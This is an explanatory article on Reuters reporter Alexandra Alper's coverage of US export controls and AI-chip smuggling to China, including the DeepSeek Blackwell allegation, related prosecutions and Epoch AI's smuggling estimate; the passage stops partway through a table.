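# Alexandra Alper's Reuters reporting on the smuggling of AI chips to China

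## Alper's beat and the export rules behind it

Alexandra Alper is a Reuters correspondent in Washington who reports on US technology restrictions against China. Since October 2022, those restrictions have covered the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Chinese companies have continued to obtain these chips, some by smuggling and some through routes that US law left open for years. Whether a purchase was legal can depend on its date. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best chips freely in early 2023 but needed US government permission by the end of that year. A report that American chips have reached a Chinese company may therefore describe a crime, a lawful purchase, or a transaction whose legality lawyers still dispute.

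### Alper's bylines

Alper's early bylines were about bank litigation. Her stories reprinted in Insurance Journal, an American trade magazine, start with a 2012 report on a fraud suit against JPMorgan. Later ones cover the White House in 2020 and then national-security regulation, including the 2024 ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software and the fight over Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel. Her regular co-author on China is Karen Freifeld. iTnews, an Australian site that reprints their work, lists fourteen joint stories between July 2019 and December 2024, and the early ones are mostly about the telecoms company Huawei.

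Chips became the main subject of Alper's reporting in 2022. On 12 September, iTnews carried Alper's story that President Biden would broaden curbs on shipments of chips and chipmaking tools to China, and the government issued the curbs on 7 October. Days later, Alper covered Washington's addition of the memory-chip maker YMTC and 30 other Chinese firms to its "unverified" list, after US officials had been unable to inspect them. These inspections, called end-use checks, confirm that exported goods are where, and with whom, the exporter said they would be. In March 2023, Alper reported on a Republican lawmaker's questions about $23 billion in licences for blacklisted Chinese firms.

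Their October 2023 exclusive bears most directly on how Chinese companies get chips. *Biden eyes adding AI chip curbs to Chinese companies abroad* (Alper and Freifeld, 2023) reported a plan to close a loophole, citing four people familiar with the matter. The 2022 curbs had stopped shipments to China itself but had left Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries with "unfettered access", in the words of the version published as Reuters' *Tech war*. A package of rules then brought those subsidiaries under the licence requirement. It included *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. That rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, issues licences and investigates violations. In December 2024 Alper and Freifeld reported that large cloud companies might get a gatekeeping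 role over access to AI chips outside the US. A month later BIS issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule.

That is a good record for stories built on anonymous sources, but those stories were about the officials' own government's plans, which officials know firsthand. They have to infer which chips a Chinese laboratory has in its servers, so the record lends only partial support to stories like the Reuters report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which rests on an unnamed official.

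None of the fourteen headlines is about smuggling, and readers often have to turn to Alper's colleagues for coverage of the trade itself. Jaspreet Singh's *$1 Bil Worth of Nvidia AI GPUs Smuggled into China* relayed another publication's findings on distributors in three Chinese provinces who sold restricted Nvidia processors. Reuters had reported in June 2023 that vendors in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics district were selling the barred chips, a finding that OODA Loop repeats in its digest of the October exclusive. The agency's story on the May 2026 guidance, discussed below, ran in Hong Kong's *The Standard* without a byline. Reprint sites carry only a selection of stories, so their archives can't be used to calculate percentages of Reuters' output. They do suggest that Alper and Freifeld cover what Washington is about to do, while others do much of the reporting on the market.

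### Why Washington restricts the chips, and how a licence works

Export controls are US rules that forbid sending listed goods to certain countries or buyers without an export licence, which is government permission for a given shipment. The October 2022 controls required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in China. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg calls these rules "stringent China-wide licensing requirements" in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

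BIS wrote in 2023 that the rules were meant to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its armed forces. By November 2026 the agency had added cyber-espionage, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction to its list of dangers. A chip that is good for training a chatbot is also good for these purposes, and nobody can tell from a shipping document how it will be used. The rules therefore depend mostly on the power of the chip and the nationality of the company, and only occasionally on what the company wants to compute.

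To get a licence, an exporter applies to BIS and names the goods, the buyer and the end user, which is the person or organisation that finally uses the goods, not a reseller or shipper. BIS and other agencies then review the application, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy they start from. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse the licence unless the applicant can overcome the presumption, while "case-by-case" review means they judge each application on its merits.

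The US bars the export to China of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, the generation after the H100 and H200. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China after all. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that the Justice Department revealed a large prosecution over smuggled Nvidia chips the same day. TBPN Digest's *Operation Gatekeeper* (2025) mentions a 25% tariff on the H200 sales, but BIS's summary of the licence conditions includes no such charge.

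The announcement became law on 15 January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided they have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800 and a Blackwell B200 about 36,000, so the TPP limit falls between the two generations.

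Case-by-case review comes with many conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order and that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States before the shipment leaves. The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list any remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, China or seven other places. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

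### One shipment to Malaysia

Suppose an American supplier sends 1,000 Blackwell B200 chips to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The crates may change planes in Singapore. This is transshipment, moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination, and it may be lawful. A Chinese company could end up with the computing power in three ways, and US law has treated each differently.

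**The chips leave for China.** The Malaysian buyer promises to keep the chips in Johor, then flies them to Shenzhen. This is diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared or permitted, and it is what most people mean by smuggling. Shipping the chips from Malaysia to China has required a licence since October 2022, and BIS would review an application with a presumption of denial. The same presumption would apply to H200s, because the January 2026 relaxation covers only exports from the United States.

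The export rules were weakest on the first leg, from the supplier to Malaysia. If the buyer was not a Chinese company's subsidiary, the supplier needed no licence in practice, so BIS had no application to examine before the chips left. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which BIS judges to present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Location verification is attractive because a licence still doesn't show where a chip is six months later. It is a technical check that a chip is in, or near, the place where it is permitted to be.

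In this case, the chips stay in the Johor data centre, which belongs to a subsidiary of a company headquartered in China. The purchase doesn't require anyone to lie, and it has needed a licence only since 17 November 2023.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule incorporated the subsidiary requirement for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme, which left it unclear whether the older requirement still applied. BIS did not clarify this for a year, until it posted *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) on Sunday 31 May. In it, BIS stated that the requirement had applied all along to any company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself is located.

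It is unclear how many chips were sold in the meantime. In its story on the guidance, Reuters quoted Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, who thought Chinese companies had been buying them "very likely at scale". It also cited an estimate in the hundreds of thousands, but this came from one unnamed industry source with no visible method, so it is uncertain. The legal status of those sales is also unclear. Reuters called the gap a "potential loophole" that the Commerce Department had created, while Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) calls it an ambiguity and treats the 2023 requirement as still in full force. If BIS is right, a supplier who sold to the Johor subsidiary without a licence in January 2026, for example, broke the law. Yet BIS also told bona fide data-centre operators that they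 need not stop using the chips "until further notice".

The H200 policy makes this route even stranger, because a Chinese company can now get case-by-case review for H200s going to a data centre in Shanghai but faces a presumption of denial for the same chips going to its subsidiary in Johor.

**A Chinese company rents chips that stay in Malaysia.** This time a genuinely Malaysian firm owns the Johor data centre and sells computing time over the internet to a customer in Beijing. For years the export rules did not cover this. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to them, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Alper and Freifeld flagged the gap in their 2023 exclusive, three years before Washington acted.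 "Chinese persons can completely legally access the same chips from anywhere in the world," the think-tank researcher Timothy Fist said in the copy carried by Asia Financial (2023).

The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a supplier has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones that operate as a whole. This is about 760 H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips), or about a third of the Johor shipment. An operator that starts with Malaysian customers and later switches to Chinese ones needs a licence when it switches. BIS excluded the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, one of the few cases where the purpose of the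 computing matters.

The rule exempts US-headquartered firms from the five-country requirement but not from the remote-access control. An American-owned data center in Johor that rents 500 B200s to a Beijing laboratory would still come under that control.

Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the press release from BIS (2026). *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that it came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore that is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down days before the rule came out, after reports about his personal relationships, including one with a business associate at Megaspeed. He was back by 28 November, when The Star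 published *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026).

### When the November rule takes effect

News accounts disagree about the rule's timetable. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to obtain the new licences. The rule's text is stricter, because BIS made the whole rule effective on publication in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026. A new sale to Malaysia has needed a licence since that day.

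The 90 days apply only to data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies before publication. Those that want to continue must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies a separate 30-day clause for certain shipments already in transit. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the rule in response.

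The rules are least settled for rental deals from before 19 November. BIS commented on the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls those comments "significant but contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have reason to contest what BIS said.

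## The DeepSeek story: what an unnamed official said

On 23 February 2026, Steve Holland and Alexandra Alper reported that DeepSeek had trained its next AI model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips despite the US ban. Their source was an unnamed senior Trump administration official. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, had shaken stock markets a year earlier with models that rivalled some of the best American ones.

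The story has at least two versions. The earlier version, Reuters' *DeepSeek Used Nvidia's Blackwell Chips to Train AI Models Says US Official* (2026), ends with the credit "Reporting by Steve Holland and Alexandra Alper". A fuller version, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), followed within a day and added comments from two former officials.

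### The claims one by one

The official said without qualification that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Blackwells, but hedged the other claims. The chips were "likely" clustered at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The US government "believes" that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. Holland and Alper did not explain what those indicators were.

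The official also thought that the model "likely" relied on distillation, which means training a newer model on the answers or judgements of a stronger one. The stronger models would be those of American companies including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar allegations. This accusation is separate from the one about chips, since a company can distil a rival's model through an ordinary account, on whatever hardware it owns.

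The official declined to say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The official said only that "we're not shipping Blackwells to China", describing the policy without saying who got around it, so Reuters wrote that the training "could represent" a violation of export controls. The official also would not say whether the news would affect a pending decision on whether to let DeepSeek buy H200s.

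Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department responded. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "drawing ideological lines" and to the "expansive use of export controls", without addressing what DeepSeek had done.

The fuller version states the official's claims with more certainty than the official did. It calls the remarks the US government's "confirmation", and its last paragraph places the chips in Inner Mongolia without the word "likely". The two former officials went further. Chris McGuire said that China's leading AI companies were "brazenly violating U.S. export controls", and Saif Khan, who also worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, spoke of "smuggled Blackwells". The official had declined to say how the chips reached DeepSeek, so smuggling was the former officials' inference. It is reasonable if the chips really are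 in Inner Mongolia, but that was one of the claims the official hedged.

### Two earlier accusations

In June 2025, a senior State Department official had already told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies. 3DTested's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*, which relays the Reuters story, says DeepSeek obtained an unknown number of H100s. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had built for China to fit the 2022 limits.

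That reply does not rule out illicit H100s, because a company can own them alongside lawful H800s. Nvidia also knows more about its own sales than about what resellers passed on.

The Blackwell accusation also predated Holland and Alper's story. In December 2025 the technology outlet The Information published *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, six unnamed sources described a smuggling operation that used fake data centres as fronts and supplied DeepSeek with "several thousand" Blackwells. The smugglers allegedly dismantled the equipment overseas and brought it into China. Nvidia said that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test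 US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). DeepSeek did not respond then either.

Holland and Alper first called their news "not previously reported", but the later version of their story credits The Information and presents only the government's confirmation as new. The Information's December report is in some ways more useful than theirs, because it had six sources and described a method that investigators could check against shipping records and empty buildings. The February official added the government's endorsement and a probable location. Outsiders can't tell whether the two reports are independent, because the official may have relied on separate intelligence or on the same people who had talked to The Information.

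### What one unnamed official can establish

The February story is good evidence that at least some people in the government thought DeepSeek had Blackwells. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because the official withheld everything a reader would need to judge the claim. "Senior Trump administration official" could describe someone who had read the intelligence or someone who had heard about it in a meeting. An unnamed source also faces few consequences for being wrong.

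Several people had a stake in the disclosure because of its timing. H200 shipments had stalled over the conditions attached to Trump's December approval. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that selling to China discourages Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers from catching up. Their opponents feared that the chips would help China's military. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, had written to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in late January that Nvidia's technical support had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s.

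A story about DeepSeek and banned chips suited the opponents of H200 sales, and McGuire and Khan immediately used it to argue against them. McGuire argued that companies that ignore export controls would also ignore a condition against military use. Khan argued that dependence on smuggled chips shows how few good ones China makes, which would make H200s "a lifeline". But supporters of the sales could argue that if DeepSeek gets Blackwells anyway, refusing it a weaker chip costs Nvidia money and achieves little. We can only guess at the official's motive, and the official could be right even with a stake in the debate.

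The official's prediction that DeepSeek would remove traces of Blackwell is a bigger problem for testing the claim. A trace in a released model would support the accusation, but the lack of one wouldn't count against it, because the official had already said the traces would be removed. Serial numbers from the Inner Mongolia site, or a prosecution that named DeepSeek as the end user, would be better evidence about location. A rental contract and computer logs showing that the training run took place outside China would refute the claimed location.

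### What DeepSeek disclosed in April

Reuters had expected the model within days. DeepSeek released a preview of it, DeepSeek-V4, on 24 April in a large version, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that DeepSeek had trained its earlier V3 and R1 models on Nvidia chips but "did not say whether the same applied to V4".

Hours after the release, Huawei announced that its Ascend chips had done part of Flash's training. Hugging Face, the platform where most developers publish open models, analyzed its 4,000 most downloaded models as of early May and reported that DeepSeek had not documented that either. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei's engineers presented their work on V4 as support for inference (running a finished model), and that leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training.

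The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) contains some hints about which chips DeepSeek used. DeepSeek's engineers tested a method for hiding communication delays between chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. It sped up ordinary use by 1.5 to 1.73 times, and they published the code for the Nvidia version. This shows that they had Nvidia chips, which nobody disputed. They also trained parts of V4 to work with four-bit numbers, a format that Blackwell chips handle directly and Nvidia's previous generation does not. This is consistent with the accusation, but it is weak evidence because engineers can simulate four-bit rounding on older chips.

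DeepSeek admitted to a shortage of computing power. It priced Pro at up to 12 times as much as Flash, blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", and expected the price to fall once Huawei's newer chips arrived in quantity. The shortage doesn't show whether DeepSeek had smuggled Blackwells, because a company with a few thousand of them would still be short of computing power.

The distillation claim has advanced less. On the day of the release, Reuters reported that the State Department had cabled embassies to warn foreign governments about alleged theft of intellectual property by DeepSeek and other Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*. The cable made the accusation a diplomatic matter, but it isn't proof. DeepSeek's report uses the word "distillation" for a different step, in which its engineers trained separate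 specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Because the specialist models were DeepSeek's own, this step neither supports nor undermines the official's claim.

### Traces of Blackwell in the published model

The first technical evidence came on 12 November 2026, when Will DePue published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Before training, software fills the weights with random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. How a chip lays out these initial numbers depends partly on how many processor cores it has. Faint traces of the initial numbers survive training. DePue recovered these traces and searched about six trillion combinations of seed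 and layout for one that reproduced them.

V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 cores, which is Nvidia's B200 or B300. V4-Pro matched one with 152 cores, which is the GB200 or GB300. All four chips belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H200.

This is strong evidence. A search that large should produce a match of about 8 sigma by chance (sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation). DePue identified six Blackwell models from four Chinese companies, and the best evidence for each ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. DePue reproduced the V4-Flash match on a physical Blackwell chip and ruled out the only known alternative for that model, a specially configured AMD chip. DePue considers the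 AMD explanation very unlikely for V4-Pro.

The fingerprint identifies the chip that created the starting weights. It does not prove that DeepSeek then trained the model on the same cluster, though that is a natural assumption. Huawei's claim about Flash can therefore also be true if DeepSeek started the model on Blackwells and did some of the later training on Ascend chips.

DePue also estimated how many chips the training would have taken. The usual approximation for the number of operations is six times the parameters a model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), times the number of training tokens. For V4-Pro this is 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10²⁵ operations. If the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed for two to three months, DeepSeek needed about 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, within a plausible range of 750 to 6,000. Flash needed perhaps 1,000 to 1,500. The same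 arithmetic gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, and DeepSeek disclosed using 2,048. The Blackwell figures are compatible with the "several thousand" in The Information's report.

So the official was probably right about the central claim. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove the signs, but it left at least this one, perhaps because nobody there knew it existed. The method cannot test the June 2025 accusation, because H100s and H800s leave the same fingerprint.

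### Were the chips in China?

Unemployment Labs says its findings do not establish where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access or whether anyone broke the law. Whether the February story describes smuggling depends largely on those points. If the Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia, someone had diverted them. If they were in Malaysia or Thailand, DeepSeek may have rented them lawfully under the rules at the time, or a subsidiary may have bought them during the year when BIS left its licence requirement unclear.

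Events since February have made the overseas explanations easier to believe. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials worried Chinese firms had acquired the chips through foreign subsidiaries. That summer the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI, a rival of DeepSeek, had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model also has the Blackwell fingerprint. For DeepSeek, though, the only two accounts that give a location put the chips in China, and both rely on unnamed sources.

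Smuggling has also become harder to dismiss. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported on 27 November that the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in China, had installed a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The site is linked to Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, which US officials also suspect of smuggling. Nothing connects the rack to DeepSeek, and the Yangtze delta is far from Inner Mongolia. But the rack's presence shows that someone can get an entire Blackwell system into China, roughly what Nvidia had called far-fetched a year earlier.

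Nvidia's position has since changed. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that the company's advanced chips had been smuggled into China. Huang maintains that Nvidia complied with the rules and did not know about the smuggling. According to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company. Those letters concern Megaspeed, so they may reveal little about DeepSeek.

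## What court cases and trade records show about the routes to China

Prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have described the routes in far more detail than any unnamed official has, and they will have to prove what they allege. Most of the schemes they describe work in much the same way. A reseller or front company orders AI servers, which usually hold eight chips each, and tells the supplier that it will be the end user. The servers go to a third country that the supplier could ship to without a licence, and someone there sends them on to China.

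Smugglers lie at the start, while the servers are still several steps from China. A prosecutor can sometimes prove the lie without finding out where the servers went.

### Singapore's fraud case

An anonymous tip about servers bound for Malaysia started the Singapore investigation. Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 and told a court two weeks later that the transactions totaled $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025).

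The fullest account of the charges is the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Jenny Lim were key officers of three companies in the Aperia group. Between November 2023 and February 2025, they allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Li Ming, who controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep the servers and lease them out. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which they say Wei bought partly with the proceeds.

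On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 offences. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that two companies where Shi held senior posts had bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police say Shi had reason to believe the servers came from fraud. At eight chips each, 917 servers would hold about 7,300 chips. The case now covers five people and six companies.

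All of this is still alleged. Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting every charge, and their lawyers want the court to consider the "regulatory flux" of the time, Alkhatib (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case*.

Even convictions might not show that the servers reached China. Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Its prosecutors have charged people with deceiving suppliers, so they need to prove a false statement about the end user, but not where the servers ended up. When the home affairs minister first described the case, in March 2025, the government knew the servers had gone to Malaysia but not whether they had stayed there.

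### The American prosecutions

US prosecutors charge people under the export and smuggling laws, so their cases deal more directly with China. The earliest guilty plea among the large cases comes from Operation Gatekeeper, the Texas investigation that the Justice Department revealed on the day Trump announced the H200 sales. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They and others had "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped fund the scheme. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and his sentencing was set for February 2026.

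The $160 million figure overstates the value of the chips that reached China because it includes attempted exports. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, attributes only 1,776 chips to Hao Global and notes that they are believed to have reached China "per the plea deal". At $25,000 a chip, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Singapore case, they would have cost about $44 million. Agents also seized chips worth more than $50 million in the wider operation.

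The same Justice Department announcement covered charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who allegedly worked with a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. Prosecutors say Gong's associates told suppliers the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence, then prepared them for export from American warehouses. Some of these chips may never have passed through Southeast Asia. Neither man had been convicted when the department announced the complaints against them.

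The Florida case of November 2025, in which prosecutors charged four people, was much smaller. Epoch AI lists it under a company name, Janford Realtor, and counts 400 A100s, the generation before the H100. Together they have about the computing power of 126 H100s.

The Super Micro indictment of March 2026 alleges smuggling on a much larger scale. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Each faced three conspiracy counts, for violating export controls, smuggling and defrauding the United States, according to CFO Dive. Reuters, in a story by Kanishka Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, reported that the Justice Department accused the three of helping to smuggle "at least $2.5 billion" of technology to China. Super Micro is not a defendant and said it had cooperated with investigators.

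According to Converge Digest, the $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers purchased through the scheme in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that about $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also allege, without giving a figure, that most of the servers ordered through the scheme ended up there. According to a passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch AI, the buyer, called Company-1, "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers. This makes it reasonable to infer that most of them went to China, but it is weaker evidence than a delivery record.

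Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, the fourth for conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. A participant has now admitted that the conspiracy existed, but his plea does not establish how many servers reached China. Liaw can still dispute that number and his own role.

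More cases have followed. Taiwan brought charges in August 2026, and US authorities have since arrested a California technology company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

Alper has no byline on Reuters' Super Micro story or its report on Jenny Lim's first charge, just as she had none on the agency's earlier smuggling stories. Her regular co-author Freifeld shares the byline on the Super Micro story, and Yong (2026) covered the charge in *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*.

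### How Singapore and Malaysia see it

Singapore's government rejects the idea that the country is a smuggling hub. Its ministers have pointed out that Nvidia bills many customers through Singapore without shipping anything there. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. This is a good reason not to treat Nvidia's Singapore sales figures as a measure of smuggling, but it does little to answer the fraud case, in which the companies bought servers from Dell and Super Micro and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia.

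Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs also says Super Micro "provided limited cooperation" when police sought its records to check what buyers had declared. From September 2025, the police asked the US Justice Department and the FBI several times to intervene, and they say they got little back. Super Micro's claim that it cooperated was about the American case, so both statements could be true. If the ministry is right, limited help from the United States partly explains why nobody has publicly traced the servers beyond Malaysia.

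After Washington announced the November licence requirement, Singapore called itself "a trusted international business hub" and said it was going through the details with US officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

Malaysia has required its own permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, and customs officers have used the law at least twice this year. In June they seized 72 server units worth RM52.9 million (about US$13 million) at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October, Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported another seizure. Both shipments had false customs descriptions and were bound for another place in Asia that officials did not name. They are physical evidence of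 the Malaysian leg of the route, but their combined value is only about a fifteenth of that in the Singapore case.

Malaysian police have been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub or worked through local proxy companies. In November 2026, Home Minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail called the investigation "very complex" and did not say whether the evidence supported the American allegations, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that the trade ministry is checking with customs whether chips imported by Megaspeed and its Malaysian affiliate later left the country.

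About half of the financing deals for Malaysia's upcoming data centres had stalled, according to bankers cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). This gives the government financial reasons both to look strict on smuggling and to avoid finding that the problem is large.

### Shipments and contracts in public records

Researchers can look for smuggled chips in trade records without relying on court cases. The research nonprofit C4ADS (2026) searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

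This supports the prosecutors' account of the route and adds two countries to it, but it provides little evidence of the volume. The total is about half of one per cent of the Super Micro figure. Much of the difference arises because C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the records. The servers that Malaysia seized in June were travelling as "computer components", so a search for Nvidia chips would have missed them, along with any other shipment whose sender lied on the form. C4ADS is surely right that its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

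C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers government contracts in China from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, in which universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. The chips were often a small part of a large order, and the sellers were often regional companies without a licence to sell Nvidia products.

The published examples are less clear-cut than the total. A state telecoms institute bought four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University had only invited bids for two A800s and ten gaming cards. Peking University's medical campus bought Nvidia networking equipment and a Huawei server. The entry for a fourth institution lists a facial recognition server without naming a chip.

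The contracts also don't show when the chips entered China. Nvidia sold A100s there until the October 2022 controls, and it lawfully sold the A800, which it designed for the Chinese market, for about another year. A restricted chip that a university bought under a 2025 contract could have entered the country years earlier. These contracts are better evidence that restricted chips are available in China than that someone recently smuggled them in.

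### Epoch AI's estimate of the total

Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through 2025, including undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI starts from a list of publicly alleged cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. This is the "nearly 300,000" in its summary, and about 45% of the median. The other 55% is inferred. The list itself draws heavily on journalism:

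| Cases on Epoch AI's list | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | about 111,000 | Press investigation |
| Singapore fraud case | about 15,600 | Singapore charges |
| Brokers and small sellers | about 9,200 | Press interviews |
| Three smaller US cases, including Florida and Hao Global | about 3,500 | US prosecutions |

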